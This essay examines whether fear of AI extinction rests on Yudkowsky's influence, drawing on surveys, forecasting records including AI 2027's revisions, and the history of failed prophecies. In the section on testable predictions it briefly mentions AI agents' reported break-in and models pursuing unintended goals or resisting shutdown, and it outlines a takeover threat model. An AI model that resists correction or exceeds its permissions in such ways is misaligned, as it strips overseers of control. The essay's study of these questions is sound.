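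In the early 2010s, when Yudkowsky's essays were its main attraction, LessWrong surveyed its readers on which disaster was most likely to wipe out most of humanity by 2100. More respondents chose an engineered pandemic than unfriendly AI, so many of his keenest readers did not rank the dangers as he did.

People who work on AI risk have given more precise answers. In 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reported the views of 44 of them. Their median estimate was about 20% for the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and about 30% for the chance that it would be drastically worse because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended.

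In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential-risk work estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Only nine people gave 70% or more. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing an outlook, which makes such a wide range more surprising. The guest list may have under-represented the people closest to Yudkowsky.

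AI researchers in general typically give about 5% when asked a similar question. The summit's median is about 20 points above theirs and 70 points below Yudkowsky's.

Staff and former staff of AI companies are just as divided. Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher, puts the risk at more than 10% within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes some higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

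Such numbers may not even reflect the same kind of belief. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Yudkowsky's figure cannot mean that, because someone who says 95% is claiming to be nearly sure. So the first prediction fails for his confidence but holds for his general view that the danger is serious, though many of these people chose their jobs because they already thought so.

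### Whether more contact brings more agreement

MIRI's staff have had the most contact with Yudkowsky, and they fit the second prediction. In the 2021 survey, respondents who marked MIRI as their employer gave much higher estimates than everyone else, as a commenter on the EA Forum version, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, had predicted.

But people who already fear AI are more likely to apply to an institute that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe. This kind of sorting can be very strong. Before the speakers began at a public event about AI at Harvard, audience members gave an average estimate of 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That was about three times AI researchers' average in 2023. Part of the gap probably comes from changes in the question's wording and two more years of AI progress.

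A LessWrong user who analysed one of the site's surveys illustrated the problem of self-selection with a push-up club. The club's members can do more push-ups than other people, partly because people who like push-ups join. A clean test of LessWrong's influence would require paying random people to spend six years on the site, which nobody is going to do.

Looking at people who changed their minds is more practical. Christiano had known Yudkowsky's arguments for many years and had rejected several of them. In September 2026 he said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). AI had changed by then, but his exposure to Yudkowsky had hardly changed.

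### Deference among effective altruists

Contact with Yudkowsky could also lead people to believe in AI risk through deference, adopting the belief because someone they trust holds it, without judging the argument themselves. Most of the evidence about deference is indirect.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has published a critical list of Yudkowsky's past predictions, pointed to the reaction to Yudkowsky's 2022 post about dying with dignity. The post contained no significant new arguments, yet it strongly affected many readers. Garfinkel could not imagine a similar post by someone else having nearly as much impact. He thought it natural and rational for newcomers to give weight to the views of people who know a subject better, but saw no reason to give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

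The reaction is good evidence that Yudkowsky can change a community's mood. It is weaker evidence that he changes beliefs, because nobody compared readers' estimates before and after the post. Another safety researcher answered Garfinkel that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky deserves a lot of deference in those decisions. But this researcher thought there was a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident about exact probabilities. Most people in the surveys seem to have followed the same approach, since they work on the problem Yudkowsky publicised but give much lower estimates than he does.

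Attendees at the 2026 summit said which dangers should get more or less of the community's effort. On average they favoured slightly less effort on AI systems seizing power for themselves, which is Yudkowsky's central concern. But 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on people using AI to seize power. The critic of the guest list pointed out that widely read memos by high-status members had promoted the second danger. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. If deference did affect the answers, attendees were deferring to people other than Yudkowsky.

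Han makes a similar observation about rationalist bloggers. He thinks the community may be turning into a "fandom", which he considers less edgy than a cult. He describes Scott Alexander as the father figure whose approval everyone craves.

### What AI researchers think

The third prediction is about people Yudkowsky has had little influence on. AI researchers are a good group to ask, because most of them learned their subject at universities and companies.

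*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early survey of experts, who thought there was about a one-in-three chance that machines of roughly human ability would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The survey is a poor test of whether belief in AI risk depends on Yudkowsky, because a bad outcome can fall far short of extinction and Bostrom was himself a leading advocate of worrying about superintelligence.

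The research group AI Impacts asked about the worst outcomes more directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports its October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. On one question, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high answers.

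An earlier round suggests that the worry did not simply spread outwards from LessWrong. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports a median 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, the same as in 2016, even though the rationalist and effective altruist communities put a lot of money and effort into the subject over those six years. Opinion varied widely, however, with 48% of respondents giving at least 10% and 25% giving zero.

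AI Impacts is not neutral. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers worried the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm, and that AI Impacts had received money from funders who promote effective altruism. Han names Katja Grace, who leads the survey, among LessWrong's early top writers. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

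The wording of the questions affects the answers. In 2022 the median estimate for extinction caused by a failure to control AI was 10%, but the median for extinction from AI of any kind was 5%, even though the first cannot be more likely than the second. Different people may have answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but it would be unwise to rely on the difference between 5% and 10%.

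For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed people who had published AI papers. In summer 2024 they emailed 99,516 of them and got 4,260 usable responses, in what they believe is the largest survey of its kind. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. Most respondents (87%) said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

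O'Donovan and colleagues are right that most of the field was not preoccupied with extinction. But a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Asking for a single worry shows only what concerns someone most, and the low response rate makes it hard to say how well the respondents represent the field.

Among surveyed researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in all areas) was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment. Only 1% of those who did not think it inevitable had the same main worry. This difference would be expected if concern depends largely on accepting premise 1, that machines can surpass humans. But the survey included no questions about Yudkowsky, and some people may have come to expect such machines by reading him.

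Opinion has probably shifted since 2024. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. They could want this because they worry about jobs or misuse, so the result does not measure fear of extinction.

Taken literally, the third prediction is wrong, because many researchers outside the community think extinction is a real possibility, though far fewer think it is nearly certain. A critic could reply that these researchers absorbed the idea indirectly, through Bostrom's book or newspapers. Surveys cannot show where they got the idea, but the historical record can help.

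### Who made the argument, and when

The table covers nine people whom writers on AI risk often cite.

| Thinker | What they argued | Relation to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing (1951) | Thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control | Before him |
| Norbert Wiener (1960) | People who cannot interfere with a machine must be sure its purpose is the one they really want | Before him |
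| I. J. Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines | Before him |
| Vernor Vinge (1993) | Superhuman intelligence would end the human era, possibly by extinction | Before him, and a source for him |
| Steve Omohundro (2008) | Most goals give a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources | Doubtful: his own argument, but the two were in contact |
| Nick Bostrom (from 2002) | A badly programmed superintelligence could destroy humanity | Doubtful: early, but closely entangled |
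| Stuart Russell (from 1995) | Machines that pursue fixed objectives are dangerous, because people specify objectives badly | Partly apart from him |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2023) | Digital minds can pool what they learn and may soon surpass people | Mostly apart from him |
| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | Nobody knows how to make very capable AI agents safe | Mostly apart from him |

Turing, Wiener and Good all wrote before Yudkowsky was born in 1979, and together they anticipated much of the modern case. Good's intelligence explosion is a version of premise 1. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that an intelligence explosion need not mean a single program rewriting its own code. Wiener's warning is close to premise 2, that a machine may not have the goals its makers intend. Turing stated the conclusion of premise 4, that machines would prevail, but said little about how.

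Good also became a pessimist before Yudkowsky did. He opened his 1965 paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998, when Yudkowsky was still an enthusiast, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

Vinge gave his paper at a symposium in March 1993. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. Yudkowsky was one of his readers, and here the influence clearly ran from Vinge to Yudkowsky.

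The first doubtful case is Omohundro, who derived his argument from the economic theory of rational choice. He presented an early version in 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky had been writing about similar problems since 2001, and it is hard to say how much each man influenced the other.

Bostrom is the most important doubtful case because his book *Superintelligence* reached so many people. In a paper published in March 2002, he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end, some months before Yudkowsky broke with his own earlier views. But the two men had moved in the same small online circles since the late 1990s. They later wrote a paper together on the ethics of AI, and *Superintelligence* cites Yudkowsky many times. Yudkowsky therefore had some indirect influence on the people that book persuaded, even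 those who had never heard of him.

Russell and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI research succeeded in the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995. Later editions discuss Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI, so Russell certainly knew it. But he proposes his own solution, which is to make machines uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to accept correction.

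Hinton had discussed superintelligence with Bostrom by 2015, when he thought it was decades away. He changed his mind in 2023 after comparing digital systems with brains. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it almost at once, which people cannot do. He had therefore known of the argument for years, and his own field made it seem urgent.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, although his private impression is above 50%. He gives the lower figure in deference to colleagues who think the danger is smaller.

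Bengio publicly debated these dangers with Russell and Yann LeCun in 2019, but became seriously alarmed only after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has heard the same arguments but puts the risk below 0.01%. All three had encountered the idea by 2019, so exposure alone cannot explain why they now disagree.

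### The premise that admirers and critics share

Yudkowsky's most devoted admirers describe him as a lone prophet who saw the danger when nobody else did, a view he encourages in *AGI Ruin*. Hostile critics describe him as a guru who invented the danger and talked clever young people into fearing it. Both groups trace the belief to one man, though they disagree about his character. Admirers conclude that people should listen to him, while critics conclude that his character is reason enough to ignore the belief.

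Yudkowsky inherited several of the basic ideas about AI risk, and other people reached some conclusions without much help from him, so a history that credits him with those ideas is wrong. But he combined scattered warnings into a detailed case, argued it for two decades and built the community that trained or inspired many of the people now working on AI safety. Without him, concern about AI would probably have grown more slowly and might well have stayed in universities. The community's group houses and Solstice would almost certainly not exist in their present form.

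Yudkowsky's near-certainty is the part of belief in AI risk that depends most on him. It is most common among his colleagues, and most people who have argued with him for years do not share it.

Other people's agreement about the basic danger does not prove that it is real, since people who never met can make the same mistake. The early thinkers were also not all independent. Good worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War and discussed machine intelligence with him, and Vinge knew Good's work. Still, someone who loses trust in Yudkowsky has good reason to abandon a 95% estimate borrowed from him, but much less reason to dismiss Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose.

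## How the community has handled predictions that failed

People who cannot check the arguments about AI can still check the past predictions of those who make them, and how they responded when they were wrong. Critics who call the community a doomsday cult often assume it will behave like the cult in a well-known story, whose members believe more strongly than ever after the world fails to end on the appointed day. That story comes from a single, unreliable book.

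### The flood of 1954

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter argued that believers will keep their faith after a failed prediction, and recruit harder than before, under five conditions:

1. They hold the belief deeply, and it affects what they do.
2. They have taken steps because of it that are hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
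4. Events do refute it, and the believers notice.
5. They have other believers to support them.

Someone who has given up a job for a belief finds it painful to admit that the belief was false. Festinger called this kind of discomfort cognitive dissonance. Winning converts eases it, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it.

The three psychologists tested the theory on followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her group first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message saying the group had spread so much light that the flood had been cancelled. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity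 then began calling the newspapers.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. Charles Laughead, one of its leading members, had sent announcements to magazines, planned a book and lost his job for promoting Martin's teachings. The psychologists also judged similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, which the book treats as a period of little recruiting, Martin spent over an hour explaining her prophecy to a man selling cemetery plots. On 18 December, after the first predicted rescue had not come, she spent an hour and a half with an airman, which the book presents as a sign of new zeal.

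The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers believed Riecken had a special spiritual rank. On the night of the failure he said he was losing faith, then came back into the house and announced his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote down the message about the flood. Within weeks the group had dissolved. Later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the prophecy.

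Not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older view, according to a news report quoted in the blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025). A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper suspected Kelly of exaggerating the gap between the book and the facts. Martin and Laughead did keep believing in messages from space, but the book's main claim, that failure made the group recruit harder, looks very weak. Kelly also lists four later studies, of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed prophecies did not produce the predicted surge in recruiting and often reduced recruiting.

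Gordon Melton, a scholar of religion, had offered a different theory in 1985, arguing that within religious groups prophecy "seldom fails" because believers reinterpret it. They may decide that the event took place on a spiritual plane, or that they misread the date, while the rest of their religion stays intact. Melton thought that these apparent failures usually strengthen a group. Kelly re-examined the five groups Melton had cited as survivors and found that two fell apart at once, one lost many members, and the fate of another could not be verified. Groups that survive are also easier to study than groups that vanish, which makes survival look more common than it is.

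Melton's description of reinterpretation is better supported than his claim about survival. Laughead later told a magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which is the kind of reinterpretation Melton meant.

Many people who fear AI meet Festinger's first, second and fifth conditions, since they have built careers and friendships around the belief. The third and fourth are rarer, because a forecast such as "AI will probably kill everyone" has no date on which it fails. The fair test is therefore how forecasters responded when forecasts that did have dates failed. They could openly revise the forecast and say what was wrong, reinterpret it as right in some other sense, or say nothing.

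### Yudkowsky's record

Garfinkel (2022) argues in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that Yudkowsky's track record is at best fairly mixed. Two of Garfinkel's examples date from Yudkowsky's youth. Around the age of 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to cause human extinction, probably within about a decade. In 2001, he thought his own small team had a substantial chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2010. Garfinkel considered the nanotechnology forecast especially relevant because it closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI.

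Commenters objected that Yudkowsky had long since disowned his early writing, and one compared the list to attacking someone over an old school essay. Garfinkel answered that very few young people decide that a technology is about to kill everyone and then spend years working on the danger. This is a good reply, though Garfinkel is still judging Yudkowsky as he was more than twenty years earlier.

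The more damaging objection concerned how Garfinkel chose his examples. He labelled them "cherry-picked" in the list's heading, and a reader of the LessWrong link-post asked why he would publish something he knew to be misleading. Garfinkel later explained that he had read through old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, formed a poor impression, and written down the cases that first came to mind. He called it a significant oversight not to have said so at the start. His list shows that Yudkowsky has made dramatic, confident forecasts that failed, but it cannot show how often. To find that out, someone would have to collect all of Yudkowsky's dated forecasts before scoring any of them.

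Another commenter argued that pioneers will have a mixed record, and that cautious people look better only because they predict so little. This may be true, but it doesn't support a figure of 95%, and being early can itself be a sign of overconfidence.

In the twelve essays grouped as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky uses his history as an extended example of irrational belief. In one, he describes how he avoided admitting his mistake at first. In 2001 he was already working on making AI friendly, but he told himself that this was only a contingency plan, so he could leave his original argument in place. By his own account, then, he reinterpreted his position before he openly revised it. According to a summary on LessWrong, he recognised the mistake when he pictured an AI as an optimisation process, something that pushes the world towards a goal whether or not the goal is good.

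These essays mostly concern his belief that a superintelligent machine would be benevolent. He revised that belief openly, and lost the project he had built his life around as a result. The failed dates got much less attention. A blanket notice on his website says his old writing no longer counts, but it does not explain why the dates were wrong or whether the same habits might affect later forecasts.

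Yudkowsky's record on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, is also mixed. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he expected that a single project with better ideas might suddenly pull far ahead, and he gave less weight to computing power. Since then, several companies have advanced within months of one another by spending enormous sums on computing. In 2017 he argued that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, supported his side of the debate. The program did improve very fast, but it played board games and gave DeepMind no lasting lead, so his argument looks like reinterpretation. In 2023 he briefly but openly admitted to Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected the technology to become.

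### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The best-documented case is Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. In one of the two endings, it then kills almost everyone.

The title of *AI 2027* has caused a lot of confusion. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the takeoff it describes, but their median dates were later. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 5%, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median date is the end of 2030, because they see a 50% chance that the takeoff will have happened by then.

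In late November 2026, Pinker pointed out that the most likely year given in AI 2027 was about six weeks away, and joked that its authors' medians were mercifully later. But in the passage he quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030. The scenario will not be refuted if everyone is alive in January 2028, although AI research that still depended on humans then would count against it.

The table shows how the median AGI forecasts of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have changed. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded.

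| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Original forecasts |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to their model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario, and early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
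| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner | New estimates based on programmers' productivity and company revenue |
| November 2026 | The authors put 35–65% on AGI before 2028 | The same range | Evidence that AI was speeding up AI research |

By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later in only nine months, which gave sceptics good reason to be suspicious. Newspapers reported that an expert had delayed the destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained that several of these articles compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo had publicly given 2028 as his median before the scenario came out, so the complaint was not a later reinterpretation, though it could be mistaken for one because the scenario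 had no clarifying note until November 2025.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median forecasts about a year and a half earlier, because AI agents had become much better at programming. The largest change followed in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace, AI alone would account for a pace of roughly 1.7 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance. They listed possible reasons why their model had failed. They now think an AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately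 slow down.

The new forecast rests heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of judging the tests' difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some people close to the debate think the revision went too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings but pointed out that they concern the automation of AI research. They don't show whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also writes that "Past predictive failures are not what is important", which is poor advice for readers deciding whose forecasts to trust.

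Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also graded the scenario's smaller predictions. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, with more data, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They named several misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, AI companies' security was worse than predicted, and AI was a much less prominent public issue than predicted by the measure they had chosen. They wondered whether that measure was a bad one, which comes closer to reinterpretation. They are grading their own predictions, but they published them in advance, so anyone else can grade them too.

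The responses can be classified as follows:

| Forecast | Outcome | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology kills everyone within about a decade | Did not happen | Near silence, apart from disowning all his early writing |
| Yudkowsky: his team may build AGI before 2010 | Did not happen | Near silence on the date |
| Yudkowsky: superintelligence will be benevolent | Untested, but he concluded that his reasoning was wrong | Reinterpretation, then open revision |
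| Yudkowsky: better ideas matter more than computing power | Looks mostly wrong so far | Reinterpretation, then a brief open admission |
| *AI 2027*: takeoff most likely in 2027 | Not yet known | Repeated open revision, in both directions |
| *AI 2027*: China, security and public attention by mid-2026 | Mostly missed | Open revision, with some reinterpretation |

The *AI 2027* team behaves very differently from the believers in Festinger's theory. It publishes its errors in numbers, and a cult leader would be unlikely to report a 4% surprise. Other safety researchers do the same. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reconsiders earlier dates after a disappointing model release, using a trend in which the length of tasks AI can do doubled every 170 days. That trend has since sped up, so an honest revision can still make a forecast less accurate.

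A forecaster who revises every few months will always have a recent estimate that looks sensible, so readers should score the old estimates too. If forecasters use all their evidence, nobody should be able to guess the direction of their next revision. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by the end of 2022. Such a long run in one direction suggests that he was reacting too slowly to the news, which is the opposite of the error his critics would expect.

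### Forecasts that beat the sceptics

People worried about AI have predicted well how fast it would improve. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, recalls in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario in 2021. Alexander thinks someone who did not notice its date could mistake it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach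 $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, and they had reached $100 billion by July.

The largest error was in mathematics. The median respondent to a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered wild, underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

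Todd co-founded an effective altruist careers charity, so he is not a neutral judge, but he reports his own errors too. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He also notes that most forecasters, including the cautious ones, were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

Yudkowsky has one clear success of this kind. In 2021 and 2022, he and Paul Christiano estimated the probability that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, the result should, on this question alone, double a reader's odds on his view relative to Christiano's. That is a modest shift, and both men had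 thought the result unlikely.

These successes support premise 1, that machines can surpass humans, and count against anyone who dismissed fast progress as fantasy. They are very weak evidence about whether capable machines will have dangerous goals. The heads of AI companies were also among the better forecasters, only slightly too optimistic, and most of them draw very different conclusions about what to do.

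### Why extinction cannot be confirmed in advance

Nobody will be able to score a correct forecast of human extinction, so only someone who bets against it can ever be seen to win. The economist Bryan Caplan took that side in a 2017 bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of the world ending by then is 50%.

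Survival counts as evidence against the forecast, though less than people tend to think. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 10% a year and another at 0.1%. The first gives humanity a 59% chance of surviving five years, and the second gives it 99.5%. Five safe years should therefore raise a reader's odds on the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.7. Yudkowsky's forecast is even harder to test because it is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence with present methods, so safe years before then are little evidence against it.

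Warnings are also hard to test when people can act on them. Martin said that her group's goodness had prevented the flood. If governments banned advanced AI and nobody died, Yudkowsky could say that the ban had worked, and his critics could say that there had never been a danger. People can study how a ban would work, which they can't do with the goodness of Martin's group, but they could not observe what would have happened without the ban.

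The steps on the way to extinction are easier to check. If AI systems can replace the human researchers at a leading company by the end of 2027, Lifland and his colleagues will have been right about the first step. The pace of progress after that would test the idea of an intelligence explosion. If progress does not speed up much further once those systems take over the research, that would suggest each improvement makes the next one harder to find, as Hanson's side has long argued.

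Premises 2 and 3 also have observable consequences, such as models pursuing goals their makers did not intend or resisting attempts to switch them off. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 bears on both premises. Both would be less plausible if very capable systems accepted correction for years, including when they had a real opportunity to avoid it. Premise 4 is the hardest to test safely, because the only complete test of whether AI could overpower humanity is an attempt to do it.

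Since August 2026, the *AI 2027* team has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This is reasonable, because the team is campaigning for a slowdown and cannot predict whether it will get one. But if 2027 passes uneventfully, the team could also use the condition to excuse a failed forecast, since almost any new regulation could count as the reason. It could prevent this by stating now how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast and who would decide whether one had happened.

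## Whether a religious pattern shows that the arguments are wrong

The strongest conclusion that critics draw from the religious comparison is that the community's beliefs about AI are false. A description of the believers cannot establish this by itself, because it contains no information about AI. Critics also need an argument connecting how people came to fear AI, or how they behave, with whether AI is dangerous.

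### Where a belief comes from

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false solely by where the belief came from. August Kekulé, a nineteenth-century chemist, said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. That image is an ancient mystical symbol, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves.

Yet the origin of a belief is sometimes relevant. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock has no good reason to believe the answer, even if it happens to be right. A debunking argument extends this reasoning to other beliefs. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out its structure in a 2011 article on evolution and morality. One premise is a claim about what caused a belief. The other is that this cause does not track the truth, roughly meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the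 belief was true. If both premises hold, the belief is unjustified, though it may still be true.

Roger White, another philosopher, was more doubtful in 2010 about how much such arguments can achieve. One of his examples is G. A. Cohen, who noticed that he accepted a philosophical distinction largely because he had studied at Oxford, and would probably have rejected it had he gone to Harvard. This is unsettling largely because clever people at Harvard knew the same arguments and reached the opposite view. Someone who found LessWrong at seventeen, and would have laughed at AI risk had they joined a different forum, is in a similar position.

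Forecasts need a slightly different test, because a future event cannot cause anyone's belief today. It is more useful to ask whether people would still fear AI if the evidence about the four premises were different. To debunk the fear as a whole, a critic would have to show three things:

1. A particular cause, such as group pressure or a taste for stories about the end of the world, explains why most people who fear AI do so.
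2. That cause would have produced the fear even if the evidence about AI had been different.
3. People who never met that cause do not reach the same view on other grounds.

The first is plausible for some members, who found the argument, their friends and their jobs through the community. The second is harder to show. Yudkowsky was just as drawn to cosmic stakes in 2000, when he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. If the same psychological need can produce both hope and dread, it does not explain why he moved from one to the other. His own explanation, that he found a mistake in his reasoning, would account for the change. The third is probably false, since Norbert Wiener gave his warning before the community existed and Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed mainly through his own work.

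A debunking argument can therefore work against some believers, such as those who simply borrowed Yudkowsky's estimate, and leave the belief standing.

Other critics say AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products or to get rules that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied by pointing to people who share the fear but have no such financial motive. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He also pointed out that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. This is the right kind of reply to a debunking argument, but it rules out only one suspected cause. Academics who publish on AI could share some other bias, such as an inflated sense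 of their field's importance.

People who dismiss the danger have motives too. Some have invested in AI, and almost everyone would prefer to hear that life will go on as before. C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what led them to the error. Both sides in the AI debate can do this without learning anything about AI.

### Readers who have to trust and readers who can check

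If a bridge inspector drinks at work, the town has good reason to doubt the inspector's reports. But an engineer who has measured the bridge's cracks can ignore the drinking, because it adds nothing to the measurements.

Most people who read about AI risk are in the town's position. For them the community's habits are evidence, so Duncan's history of it is relevant. But some habits, such as singing together in December, have very little bearing on whether a group's claims are reliable. It matters much more whether members punish doubters, copy one another's estimates or explain away their mistakes.

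A reader who loses trust in the community should go back to whatever they would have believed about AI risk without its testimony. An unreliable warning about AI is not evidence that AI is safe.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers moved from trusting others towards checking for himself whether AI is dangerous. Other people's fear persuaded him that the question deserved his time, but he did not treat it as the answer. In summer 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. He later asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of his new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he had always been more anxious about climate change, but knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought about AI much less. He agreed to join because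 he did not know how worried he ought to be, and decided to think the question through.

Gowers also gives a calculation that may sound like Pascal's wager. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. Unlike the wager, this calculation depends on the size of the probability, and a sceptic can fairly ask why anyone thinks mathematicians could achieve such a large reduction.

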